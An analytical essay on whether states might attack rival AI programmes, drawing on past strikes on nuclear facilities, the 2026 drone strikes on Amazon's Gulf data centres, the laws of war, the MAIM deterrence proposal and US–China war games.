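Iran responded by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Eight months later the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. In the earlier example of an attack that only delays a rival, the attacker benefited if the rival needed more than about five months to rebuild. Some estimates for Iran are shorter than that and others are longer, even though the officials who made them had satellites, spies and years of inspections to draw on.

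### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) compiled a longer list, covering every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They then used statistics to work out what made this more likely. All the targets were countries without nuclear weapons.

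Countries were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a highly autocratic state, a state they had fought before, or one whose foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), with the original data and code, and got the same estimate for past conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not show that the cases were well chosen.

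*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined the effects of 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to building a bomb, which is also when the attacker has the weakest case under international law.

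The verdict on peacetime attacks rests on little evidence. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two since 1941, the Osirak raid and Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, which was presumably part of why Israel thought the raids worth trying. Governments seldom attack programmes that look too scattered to destroy, so the record probably makes peacetime attacks look more effective than they would be against harder targets. The list of attacks that governments considered but didn't carry out must also be incomplete, since leaders don't always record such discussions.

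The finding about retaliation is the hardest to apply to the United States and China, because none of the targets in the data could have replied with nuclear weapons. Fear of consequences also matters more in Fuhrmann's own case histories than in the statistics. In the early 1960s President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme, with options that included small nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States held back, partly because of the military consequences, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but also held back. Fuhrmann records one attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 war, but they did not come close to hitting it.

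*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A country that has barely started may give up, because rebuilding is expensive and foreign suppliers may refuse to help, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and may become more determined. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis. If it also holds for AI, attacks would be least effective against the two countries that strategists worry about most.

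### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). Early on 1 March some of the drones hit buildings belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

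Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The company described structural damage and disrupted power in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved".

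About 60 AWS services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. People had trouble with banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports. Cloud companies divide each region into separate clusters of buildings so that customers can switch if one fails. This protects better against a fire or a power cut than against a war, and customers in the Emirates reported outages in two clusters.

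Iran hit the sites several more times. During the uneasy truce that followed, AWS was still telling customers that repairs would take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

Iran was retaliating in a war, not trying to stop AI development. After the first strikes, Tom's Hardware could not say for certain whether Iran had aimed at Amazon. The American military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its systems. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. Since the United States was already bombing Iran, the episode is a poor guide to how Washington would respond to a peacetime strike on American data centres.

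### What an attacker would have to destroy

An attack on a data centre destroys buildings and chips, but the model weights and skilled staff that an AI company also needs will usually survive.

In June 2025 Iran could move its enriched uranium but could not copy it. An AI company could send a copy of a two-terabyte file of model weights to another city in about half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Even a training run in progress needn't be lost, because companies save copies as they go and can resume from the latest one once they find enough chips elsewhere.

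The staff are even harder to remove. Iraq rebuilt its programme around scientists who had survived the raid, and Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that Iran had the skilled people to fairly quickly rebuild anything it lost. Thousands of people work for the leading AI companies, and an attacker who tried to kill them would start a very different kind of conflict.

Chips are harder to replace, but one strike would not destroy many of them. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every seven months, the rate at which the record for a single site has been growing. Suppose also that new chips keep arriving in the planned numbers after an attack, and that there are buildings to put them in. The country then regains its earlier stock fairly soon:

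| Share of chips destroyed | Time needed to regain the earlier stock |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month |
| 25% | 2 months |
| 50% | 4 months |
| 100% | 7 months |

The attacker would have to destroy about two-thirds of the country's chips to gain five months. By Epoch AI's forecasts, even Colossus 2 will have only 5 to 8 per cent of the power of all American AI data centres in late 2027. The attacker would therefore need to destroy at least nine sites of that size, and in practice more, because most sites are smaller.

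The result changes completely if new chips stop arriving. An attacker who wants a long delay might therefore do better to attack the chip supply. The Allies did something similar in the Second World War when they attacked the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann describes a campaign that lasted from 1942 to 1944. A commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies could keep attacking because they were already at war with Germany.

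For AI, the equivalent targets would be the factories that make advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory. China would find it harder to replace lost chips than the United States would, because Huawei makes so few. Washington could also refuse to replace any Nvidia chips that China lost. After the Osirak raid, France declined to rebuild the reactor, which did as much as the bombs to keep Iraq from making plutonium for a weapon. The United States would recover faster only if the factories in Taiwan that make most of Nvidia's chips kept working.

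An attack can also make the victim try harder. Suppose a rival is 24 months from completing a powerful AI system. An attack delays it by six months, but its government then doubles the pace of work, so the remaining work takes 12 months instead of 24. The rival finishes in 18 months, six months sooner than without the attack. The Modern War Institute describes a similar danger, that an attack can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less secure. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox.

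Iraq may be a misleading example for AI, however, because its nuclear effort had plenty of room to speed up. Before the raid it had been "directionless and disorganized", according to Braut-Hegghammer's article, as quoted by USC Dornsife. The leading AI companies, by contrast, are already spending about as much as they can raise. A government could give them more money and put their laboratories under one command, but it could not double the number of chips they receive.

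### Can anyone protect a data centre?

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, claims that states cannot effectively defend data centres and that burying them would multiply construction time. If this is right, a state that bids for dominance can't escape the threat of sabotage.

The Gulf attacks partly support the first claim, since a few drones disabled buildings for months. But the Emirates are close to Iran, while China would have to hit data centres in Texas or Indiana from across the Pacific. American officials who saw missiles heading towards the middle of the country could not be sure they carried conventional warheads. Those data centres are safe for now mainly because an attacker would fear how the United States would respond. A cyberattack or a few saboteurs would carry less risk but would probably also do less damage.

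The second claim is plausible. If burying a data centre tripled the usual construction time of 18 to 24 months, a company would wait four and a half to six years. At the recent pace, the compute used for frontier training would grow more than a thousandfold in the meantime. No company would accept such a wait while its competitors built above ground.

Burying a plant doesn't guarantee its safety, since the United States bombed Fordow, which is built inside a mountain. But burial did limit who could attack Fordow, because Israel had no bomb heavy enough to reach it, and it made the damage harder to judge from outside.

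Even so, the claims do not establish that sabotage would work, because a company that cannot prevent damage can prepare to repair it. Iraq built its blow-away walls for this reason. An AI company could keep copies of its weights in several places, store spare transformers and cooling equipment, and arrange in advance to move its research to chips that normally serve customers. All of this would cost much less than burying a data centre.

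### Buying time without winning a war

Egypt's equipment losses from Israel's air attack of June 1967 were also temporary, since the Soviet Union soon replaced them. But Israel took Sinai in less than a week and already held it by the time Egypt had new aircraft.

A country that bombed a rival's data centres would have no such use for the time it gained. It could continue its own AI programme, but that programme would be just as exposed to attack. The attacker would not know how long the delay would last, and the rival's army, missiles and hackers would be as capable as before. In 1967 Egypt lost the forces it most needed to hit back with, whereas Iran still had its drones and missiles after June 2025. In the next war it fired them at the Gulf states and hit an American company's data centres.

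The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, which an attack on data centres could not destroy. Either country might still hope to keep such an attack limited, particularly if it used deniable sabotage, but whether it stayed limited would depend on how the other side responded.

### Civilian objects and military objectives

International law has separate rules for when a country may use force and what it may target. A country may use force to defend itself, but most lawyers do not accept a rival's growing strength as a sufficient reason. A preventive attack on an AI programme would therefore probably be illegal, whatever its targets.

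Once countries are fighting, Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, governs which objects they may attack. It forbids attacks on civilian objects, meaning everything that is not a military objective. A military objective has to meet two conditions:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

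If it is unclear whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is making such a contribution, the attacker must presume that it is not. China has joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but most lawyers think the basic definition binds every country as customary law. The American government reads that definition more broadly than most and includes economic targets that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. Article 56 gives nuclear power stations special protection, as Fuhrmann mentions, but the protocol has no similar rule for data centres.

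A data centre that helps an army choose its targets is probably a military objective. One training a commercial model is much harder to classify. The legal definition of a military objective includes an object's "purpose", meaning its intended future use, so an attacker could argue that the army will use the finished model. But destroying the data centre must also offer a definite military advantage, and an advantage that depends on a guess about what an unfinished model might do hardly seems definite.

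Many data centres serve banks and hospitals as well as armies. If the army's use makes a data centre a military objective, its civilian customers do not make it immune from attack. The attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and must call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. Deaths caused by a hospital losing its computer systems would count as harm. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a bank's data, or a week in which nobody can pay by card, would also count.

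Cloud computing makes this weighing very difficult. Customers share machines, and the operator can move their work between buildings, so an attacker may not know whether the army's software is in the building it plans to hit. The army probably also keeps a backup elsewhere, while a local hospital may have paid for only one site. In that case the attack could shut down the hospital's systems and barely interrupt the army's. The legal case for destroying a data centre is therefore weaker when the army is better prepared to lose it.

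## What strategists and war games conclude about attacks on AI programmes

A preventive attack on an AI programme would probably be illegal, but the raids on Osirak and Fordow were too, by the same reasoning, and they went ahead anyway. Whether a government would attack a rival's data centres depends on what its leaders hope to gain and what they fear. There is no past case to study, so analysts have tried to answer the question through argument and war games.

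Burdette and Demelash assumed, as many technology futurists claim, that AGI will radically change the balance of power, and asked what would follow for relations between states. They listed the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting and worked through three scenarios in which the temptation might lead to war. They think war is unlikely even though they grant the premise most likely to frighten a government. Even a low risk adds up, though, since a 1 per cent chance of war each year amounts to almost 10 per cent over ten years.

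The May 2025 working paper found that states are more likely to wage preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which appears to be a revised version, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, a broader category that includes acts short of war, such as planting faulty code or cutting the power to a data centre. Both versions say war is unlikely, but neither says sabotage is.

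A state with a monopoly on AGI would probably be more tempted to attack than one that is behind. It already knows what a second AGI could do, while a lagging state has to guess whether its rival's project will work. In the two-period example, the lagging state needed to be 40 per cent sure before attacking. The state with the monopoly might also have better cyberweapons, which would make an attack easier.

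The best-known monopoly on a new weapon, however, ended without an attack. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Stopping the Soviets would have meant a war with the Red Army in Europe. An American president who could have wrecked the Soviet programme with a covert cyberattack might have decided differently.

### Leaders act on what they believe

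In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that AI leads to an attack only if it gives leaders a new reason to use force and they then decide that attacking is a good idea. Most writing about AI and war deals with the new reason, but Mueller concentrates on the decision, because states often dislike and fear each other but seldom go to war.

The decision to attack an AI programme depends on what leaders expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. A government could attack to stop an AGI that its rival was never going to build. Europe's armies made a similar mistake before 1914. They believed that attackers had the advantage, so a few days seemed decisive, even though defence was much stronger.

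Mueller therefore advises the country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival is nervous. He admits that the American government has little control over this, since AI companies have investors to impress. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after his 2025 inauguration that "America Must Win the AI War". Within two months Wang had co-written the MAIM proposal, which predicts that rivals will sabotage any state that tries to win the AI war.

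Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI research, warns people who advise governments that explaining powerful AI to leaders could be dangerous if believing in it makes them attack. But leaders who have heard nothing about it are likely to learn in a hurry from whoever is most alarmed. It seems safer to tell them early and to include the reasons for doubt. In RAND's 2026 podcast *AGI Rideout*, David Frelinger calls some of the fears about AGI "self-induced", and Mueller traces several dangers to the belief that whoever crosses the threshold first will inevitably dominate the world.

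### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging a preventive attack into three strategies:

| Strategy | How it discourages an attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Makes the attack likely to fail, by defending, hiding, hardening or duplicating the targets | The defender pays in advance, and the attacker can pick whatever is still exposed |
| Threaten and respond | Makes the attack cost more than it is worth | Threats are hard to believe when the attack is small or deniable |
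| Reassure and reward | Makes not attacking more attractive | Reputations change slowly, and states can break promises |

Protection does little to deter attacks that are cheap to attempt. Suppose a successful cyberattack is worth 1 to the attacker and an attempt costs 0.01. Trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent, so a company that cuts that chance from 50 to 5 per cent will suffer less damage but just as many attempts. Now suppose the attacker also has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and losing 1 to retaliation. An attempt is now worth 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.06 on average, so a sensible attacker gives up. Mueller considers the ability to identify attackers clearly desirable under any of the three strategies.

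Retaliation is most believable after a large attack. The American AI industry is so big and spread out that crippling it with missiles would take a major bombardment, which might bring a nuclear response. Nobody would expect nuclear retaliation for sabotage below some level, but neither side knows exactly where that level lies. A government can announce what it will punish, but its rival may then do everything short of that.

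The "preempt" half of the first strategy means destroying the enemy's means of attack before it can use or even build them. Destroying weapons the enemy has yet to build would be prevention in the sense used here. Mueller includes preemption for completeness and warns that it could lead to a major war between the United States and China.

Reassurance matters because a leader compares attacking with not attacking, and will take a poor gamble if peace looks worse. Mueller's example is Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose the race to AGI for good. The United States could try to make that prospect less frightening by developing some AI jointly with Chinese companies, or by letting China see more of American AI work.

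It could also leave its data centres exposed on purpose, so that China knew it could punish any misuse of AGI. That conflicts with protecting them, and it would be hard to arrange because there are many data centres and private companies own them. Spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks cause fewer problems, since neither gives a rival much reason to feel threatened.

### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

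Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields made the battle that followed easier to win, and an attack on a data centre has seemed different because no battle would follow it. The strongest objection is that AI might itself win the war. If a rival's next AI system could find and destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons, or shoot down every missile that country fired, the data centre training it would matter as much as the airfields did in 1967. A country that left the data centre standing might soon be unable to defend itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have this kind of danger in mind when they write that a state without superintelligence might survive only as long as its rival allowed.

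James Fearon, whose gunslinger model appeared earlier, answers this objection in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI is very unlikely to end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other's cities. In his view, nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they don't make an invasion any safer. Fearon therefore expects that even enormous economic growth from AGI would do little to help a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

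Fearon complains that people often argue about AGI as if it could do anything. Each time someone proposes a defence, someone else imagines an AGI that gets round it, and no policy can survive that kind of argument. He therefore starts from what even a superintelligent system could not do:

- It could not break the laws of physics.
- It could not predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private.
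- It could not forecast the exact result of a very complicated process, because it would never have enough information.
- It could not make thousands of people and organizations change how they work without going through the usual conflicts of interest.

A disarming strike faces several of these limits. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, lorry-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand.

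Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If AI raised the chance for each launcher to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying all 100 would rise to about 90 per cent. In the formula for a nuclear first strike, with the same costs as before, the smallest prize that would justify attacking would then fall from about 200 to about 22.

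A small technical improvement could therefore make a first strike far more tempting. But the attacker would have to know that its chance of destroying each launcher was 99.9 per cent and not 99, and it could find out only by rehearsing the destruction of enemy launchers many hundreds of times. The defender can also undo the improvement by deploying 1,000 launchers, which lowers the chance of destroying them all back to 37 per cent. Or it could add decoys. An attacker with 200 missiles that cannot tell 100 launchers from 900 decoys will hit only about 20 launchers.

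This arithmetic assumes that an attacker must disable each launcher separately, but one piece of hostile code might stop them all at once by disabling the network that carries launch orders. Fearon replies that nuclear forces already partly isolate their systems from outside networks, and could isolate them more strictly, with printed tables of random codes as a backup. The disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

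Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Some new missiles change course unpredictably in flight, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver bombs in other ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate government could even smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance. That would preserve deterrence but make nuclear accidents much more likely.

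Fearon's case is convincing about a deliberate attack by a calculating government, but weaker about timing. His answers all require the threatened country to notice the danger and then build or move something, which could take years, while an intelligence explosion might produce new weapon designs in months. The attacker would also face delays in manufacturing and deploying whatever its AI had designed, and launchers are easier to hide than to find. But the threatened country might know about the project without knowing about its delays, and Fearon accepts that better first-strike weapons could make each side more afraid of the other in an intense crisis.

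Fearon also doesn't address the other half of the MAIM argument, that a rival might lose control of its system, and writes that he has no considered views on AI systems that act on their own. Nuclear retaliation can deter a government that wants to dominate, but not one that has lost control of its AI by accident.

### A battle that might follow after all

In conventional warfare, Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and AI makes weapons better at finding them. The first army to use AI well might still seize territory of limited value to its opponent. At the start of an attack on Taiwan, China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the Western Pacific, where American bases are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

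In such a war, an attack on data centres could help the attacker on the battlefield, much as Israel's attack did in 1967. If American missiles relied on AI models running in a few known buildings to find their targets, destroying those buildings would make the next day's fighting easier for the attacker. Mueller similarly notes that either country might attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan, even if AI played no part in causing the war.

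How much an army would lose from an attack on its data centres depends on how it uses AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, protection against cyberattack and "mission command", which means letting junior officers act on their own judgement within a general plan. Such forces would lose less if an enemy cut their links to a distant data centre. A military that relied on central computers for everything would give its enemy an advantage in striking data centres first, which attackers have so far lacked.

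### Is China racing for AGI?

Beijing has a strong reason to attack American AI only if its leaders expect AGI to be decisive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines four interpretations of Chinese policy to judge whether China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

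Mueller describes a Chinese strategy that would make an attack pointless. China could let the Americans spend the money and find out what works, then copy it and put it to use faster. The plan would rely heavily on spies, and sabotage would only delay the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. The strategy would suit a country with plenty of electricity and too few advanced chips.

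Transformer suggests that the American picture of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's aims. American fears date from 2017, when China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used those fears to argue against restrictions. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting facial recognition and similar technology would leave the country behind China. The companies' interest in avoiding restrictions is a reason to be suspicious of their claims, though the claims may still be true.

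*Red Kraken*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, interprets Chinese policy very differently. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave a speech presenting Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and *Red Kraken* treats it as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI. But the speech is weak evidence of a race to AGI, because a country could try to lead a global AI order by selling cheap models and writing technical standards, without attempting to build a superintelligence.

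China seems to want broad leadership in AI somewhat more than it wants AGI. But this judgement rests on outsiders' readings, and China's priorities can change faster than intelligence agencies revise their assessments. If Chinese leaders came to agree with Silicon Valley about what AGI will do, they would have a motive for preventive action even if no new data centres were built.

RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes the US and Chinese governments as having extremely negative views of each other's intentions. It also points to their November 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was modest, but the two governments reached it despite those views.

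### An American attack on Chinese AI

American strategists discuss attacking as well as being attacked. CNAS recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might "intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. "Intervene" could mean anything from tighter export controls to bombing, and recommending an exercise is not the same as recommending intervention. But Chinese officials who read the recommendation could reasonably take it as a sign that Washington is considering an attack.

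CNAS also says the United States should prepare to steal AGI technology, or work out how to copy it, if China develops it first. A state that steals a rival's model weights can close much of the gap without destroying anything, and unlike sabotage, theft gives it a working system. Generals in 1914 could not catch up with a rival's mobilization by quickly copying it. The option of theft makes an attack less attractive to the state that is behind, but more attractive to the state that is ahead if it discovers the theft.

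The study divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. A state that is behind and wants to prevent its rival from getting AGI has the most reason to attack when the rival is on the cusp. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the danger would be greater a phase later, when one country has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together because AGI may not arrive at any definite moment. A government might then never be sure that its last chance to attack had come, so it would not face a clear deadline.

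Having AGI would not automatically bring dominance either. CNAS argues that a state would first have to apply it to the economy, the armed forces or other sources of power, and that this might cost too much or fail. If the work took years, power would shift slowly even after a sudden technical breakthrough. By Powell's reasoning, a slow shift leaves more room to bargain.

### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

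*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the MAIM proposal soon after it appeared. Mueller draws on this commentary to compare a state that is losing the race to a chess player who might happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

Suppose the leader's AI programme is worth 10 and the follower's is worth 3. If the follower destroys the leader's programme and the leader retaliates in kind, the leader loses 10 and the follower only 3, so the follower gains relative to the leader. To deter the follower, the leader would have to threaten something the follower values more than its AI programme, such as its power grid or navy.

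This supports the case for MAIM on one point, because it makes a follower's threat to sabotage believable. But it also means that the leader has to retaliate outside AI if it wants to stop the sabotage, and that retaliation could turn a contest over data centres into a wider war. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side willing to run the greater risk wins. A follower that feared for its survival might accept a very high risk, and so might a leader whose cities had just lost power.

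Mazarr, writing alone, calls the MAIM proposal compelling but would replace its threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also relies on resilience. Both plans conflict with MAIM in practice, because the threat of sabotage cannot deter a state whose AI programme can survive it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's replies to Arnold apply here too. They argue that rivals would think of sabotage even without MAIM, and would try mild forms first. The second point partly answers Mazarr's complaint about preventive war, since corrupting a training run is much less severe than bombing a city. But Mueller warns that small attacks can grow into large ones, and the ladder of responses in the original proposal includes every step in between.

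Much of the disagreement becomes clearer if we separate the claims that have to be true for MAIM to keep the peace:

| Claim | Who doubts it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The first state with AGI could dominate the others | Fearon and CNAS | Nuclear retaliation survives, and AGI is hard to turn into power |
| The state that is behind believes this | CNAS and Transformer | Beijing may have other priorities |
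| It would see the bid in time | Arnold | Algorithms are invisible from outside |
| Sabotage would delay the leader for long enough | Kreps and Fuhrmann, on nuclear programmes | Peacetime attacks gained only modest delays |
| The leader would back down and not hit back harder | Rehman and colleagues | Retaliation in kind costs the leader more |

If each of the five independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about a third. An attack requires only that a government believe its rival is about to dominate it and that sabotage will help, and it can be wrong about both. MAIM could therefore fail to prevent a bid for superintelligence and still correctly explain why a government bombed a data centre.

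Formal models give some support to both camps. In the basic game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. When Root adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both states, such as misuse or loss of control, the states may have reason to cooperate to keep the technology from spreading.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first choose how closely to supervise their own AI companies, then decide in each period whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. In the model, a state that can't see what its own AI companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is holding back. Inspections also become less effective as AGI comes to seem close, because little time remains to punish a cheat.

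A made-up example shows why. Suppose a state gains 3 points by cheating, and inspectors catch a cheat 60 per cent of the time. If the state is caught, its rival ends its own restraint, and the cheat loses 1 point for every year left before AGI. With ten years left, the expected loss is 6, so cheating isn't worthwhile. With five years left, the expected loss equals the gain. With two years left, it is only 1.2, and even perfect inspection would raise it only to 2, so the state still gains by cheating. The study recommends preparing rewards and penalties that take effect after AGI arrives, such as a share in its benefits for states that held back, because these don't shrink as the date approaches.

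Many of the people who doubt MAIM or think war is unlikely work together. Mueller, Mazarr, Frelinger and Burdette have all written on the subject for RAND, and Mueller co-wrote pieces with each of the other three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, which is better evidence that the scepticism isn't confined to RAND.

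### What players do in war games

A game can bring out choices that an essay writer would not think of, because the players have to respond to each other. Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, usually has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports some of the developers' observations. The companies usually race each other, and they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI system. The developers say this concern has grown over time.

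This result is in tension with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, because in the game the state that is behind attacks with military force. But players know the game is about transformative AI, so none of them thinks the technology might disappoint. They also don't have to answer for any deaths. The game is therefore better evidence that people can reason their way to an attack than of how often a real government would order one.

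RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game its designers use to study when competitors might turn to cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress. They also want to learn what makes the competition more or less stable and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks players take, which is Mueller's question. RAND appropriately presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

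RAND's other games address the subject less directly. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders might handle AGI while also dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants face an acute crisis involving AI and work out its implications with someone playing the National Security Advisor.

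RAND's *Infinite Potential* also includes seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which Americans had to respond to an attack. The players included former federal officials. In the scenario, China stirred up American anger over jobs lost to AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. RAND's designers wrote those attacks into the script, so the games are not evidence of whether China would carry them out.

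The war games offer more evidence about how Washington might react. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart, and could not establish who was responsible soon enough for the answer to be useful. They also found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak. If real officials were as slow, a saboteur would have less reason to fear retaliation, which is the weakness Mueller saw in relying on threats. The delay could also give leaders time to calm down. German leaders had no such delay in 1914, because they knew Russia was responsible for the mobilization.

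On 21 July 2026 CSIS ran a similar exercise with members of Congress from two House committees, on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, to improve American defences against cyberattacks by AI agents. Such exercises may be most useful for teaching the participants, who would have to make or approve some of the decisions in a real crisis.

The results of these games do not give a probability of war. Even if seven games in a row ended without an attack, the true chance of an attack in each game could still be as high as one in three. The script, the choice of players and the instructions to the team playing China can also change the result.

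Games can better show whether a particular belief makes people more aggressive. The 2023 crisis games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied what players knew about a rival's AI. If two sets of groups face the same crisis and differ only in what they believe about the other side's AI, that belief is the most likely explanation for a large difference in how often they attack. The difference has to be large. If 10 of 20 groups attacked in one version and 4 of 20 in the other, a gap that size would still occur by chance about one time in ten.
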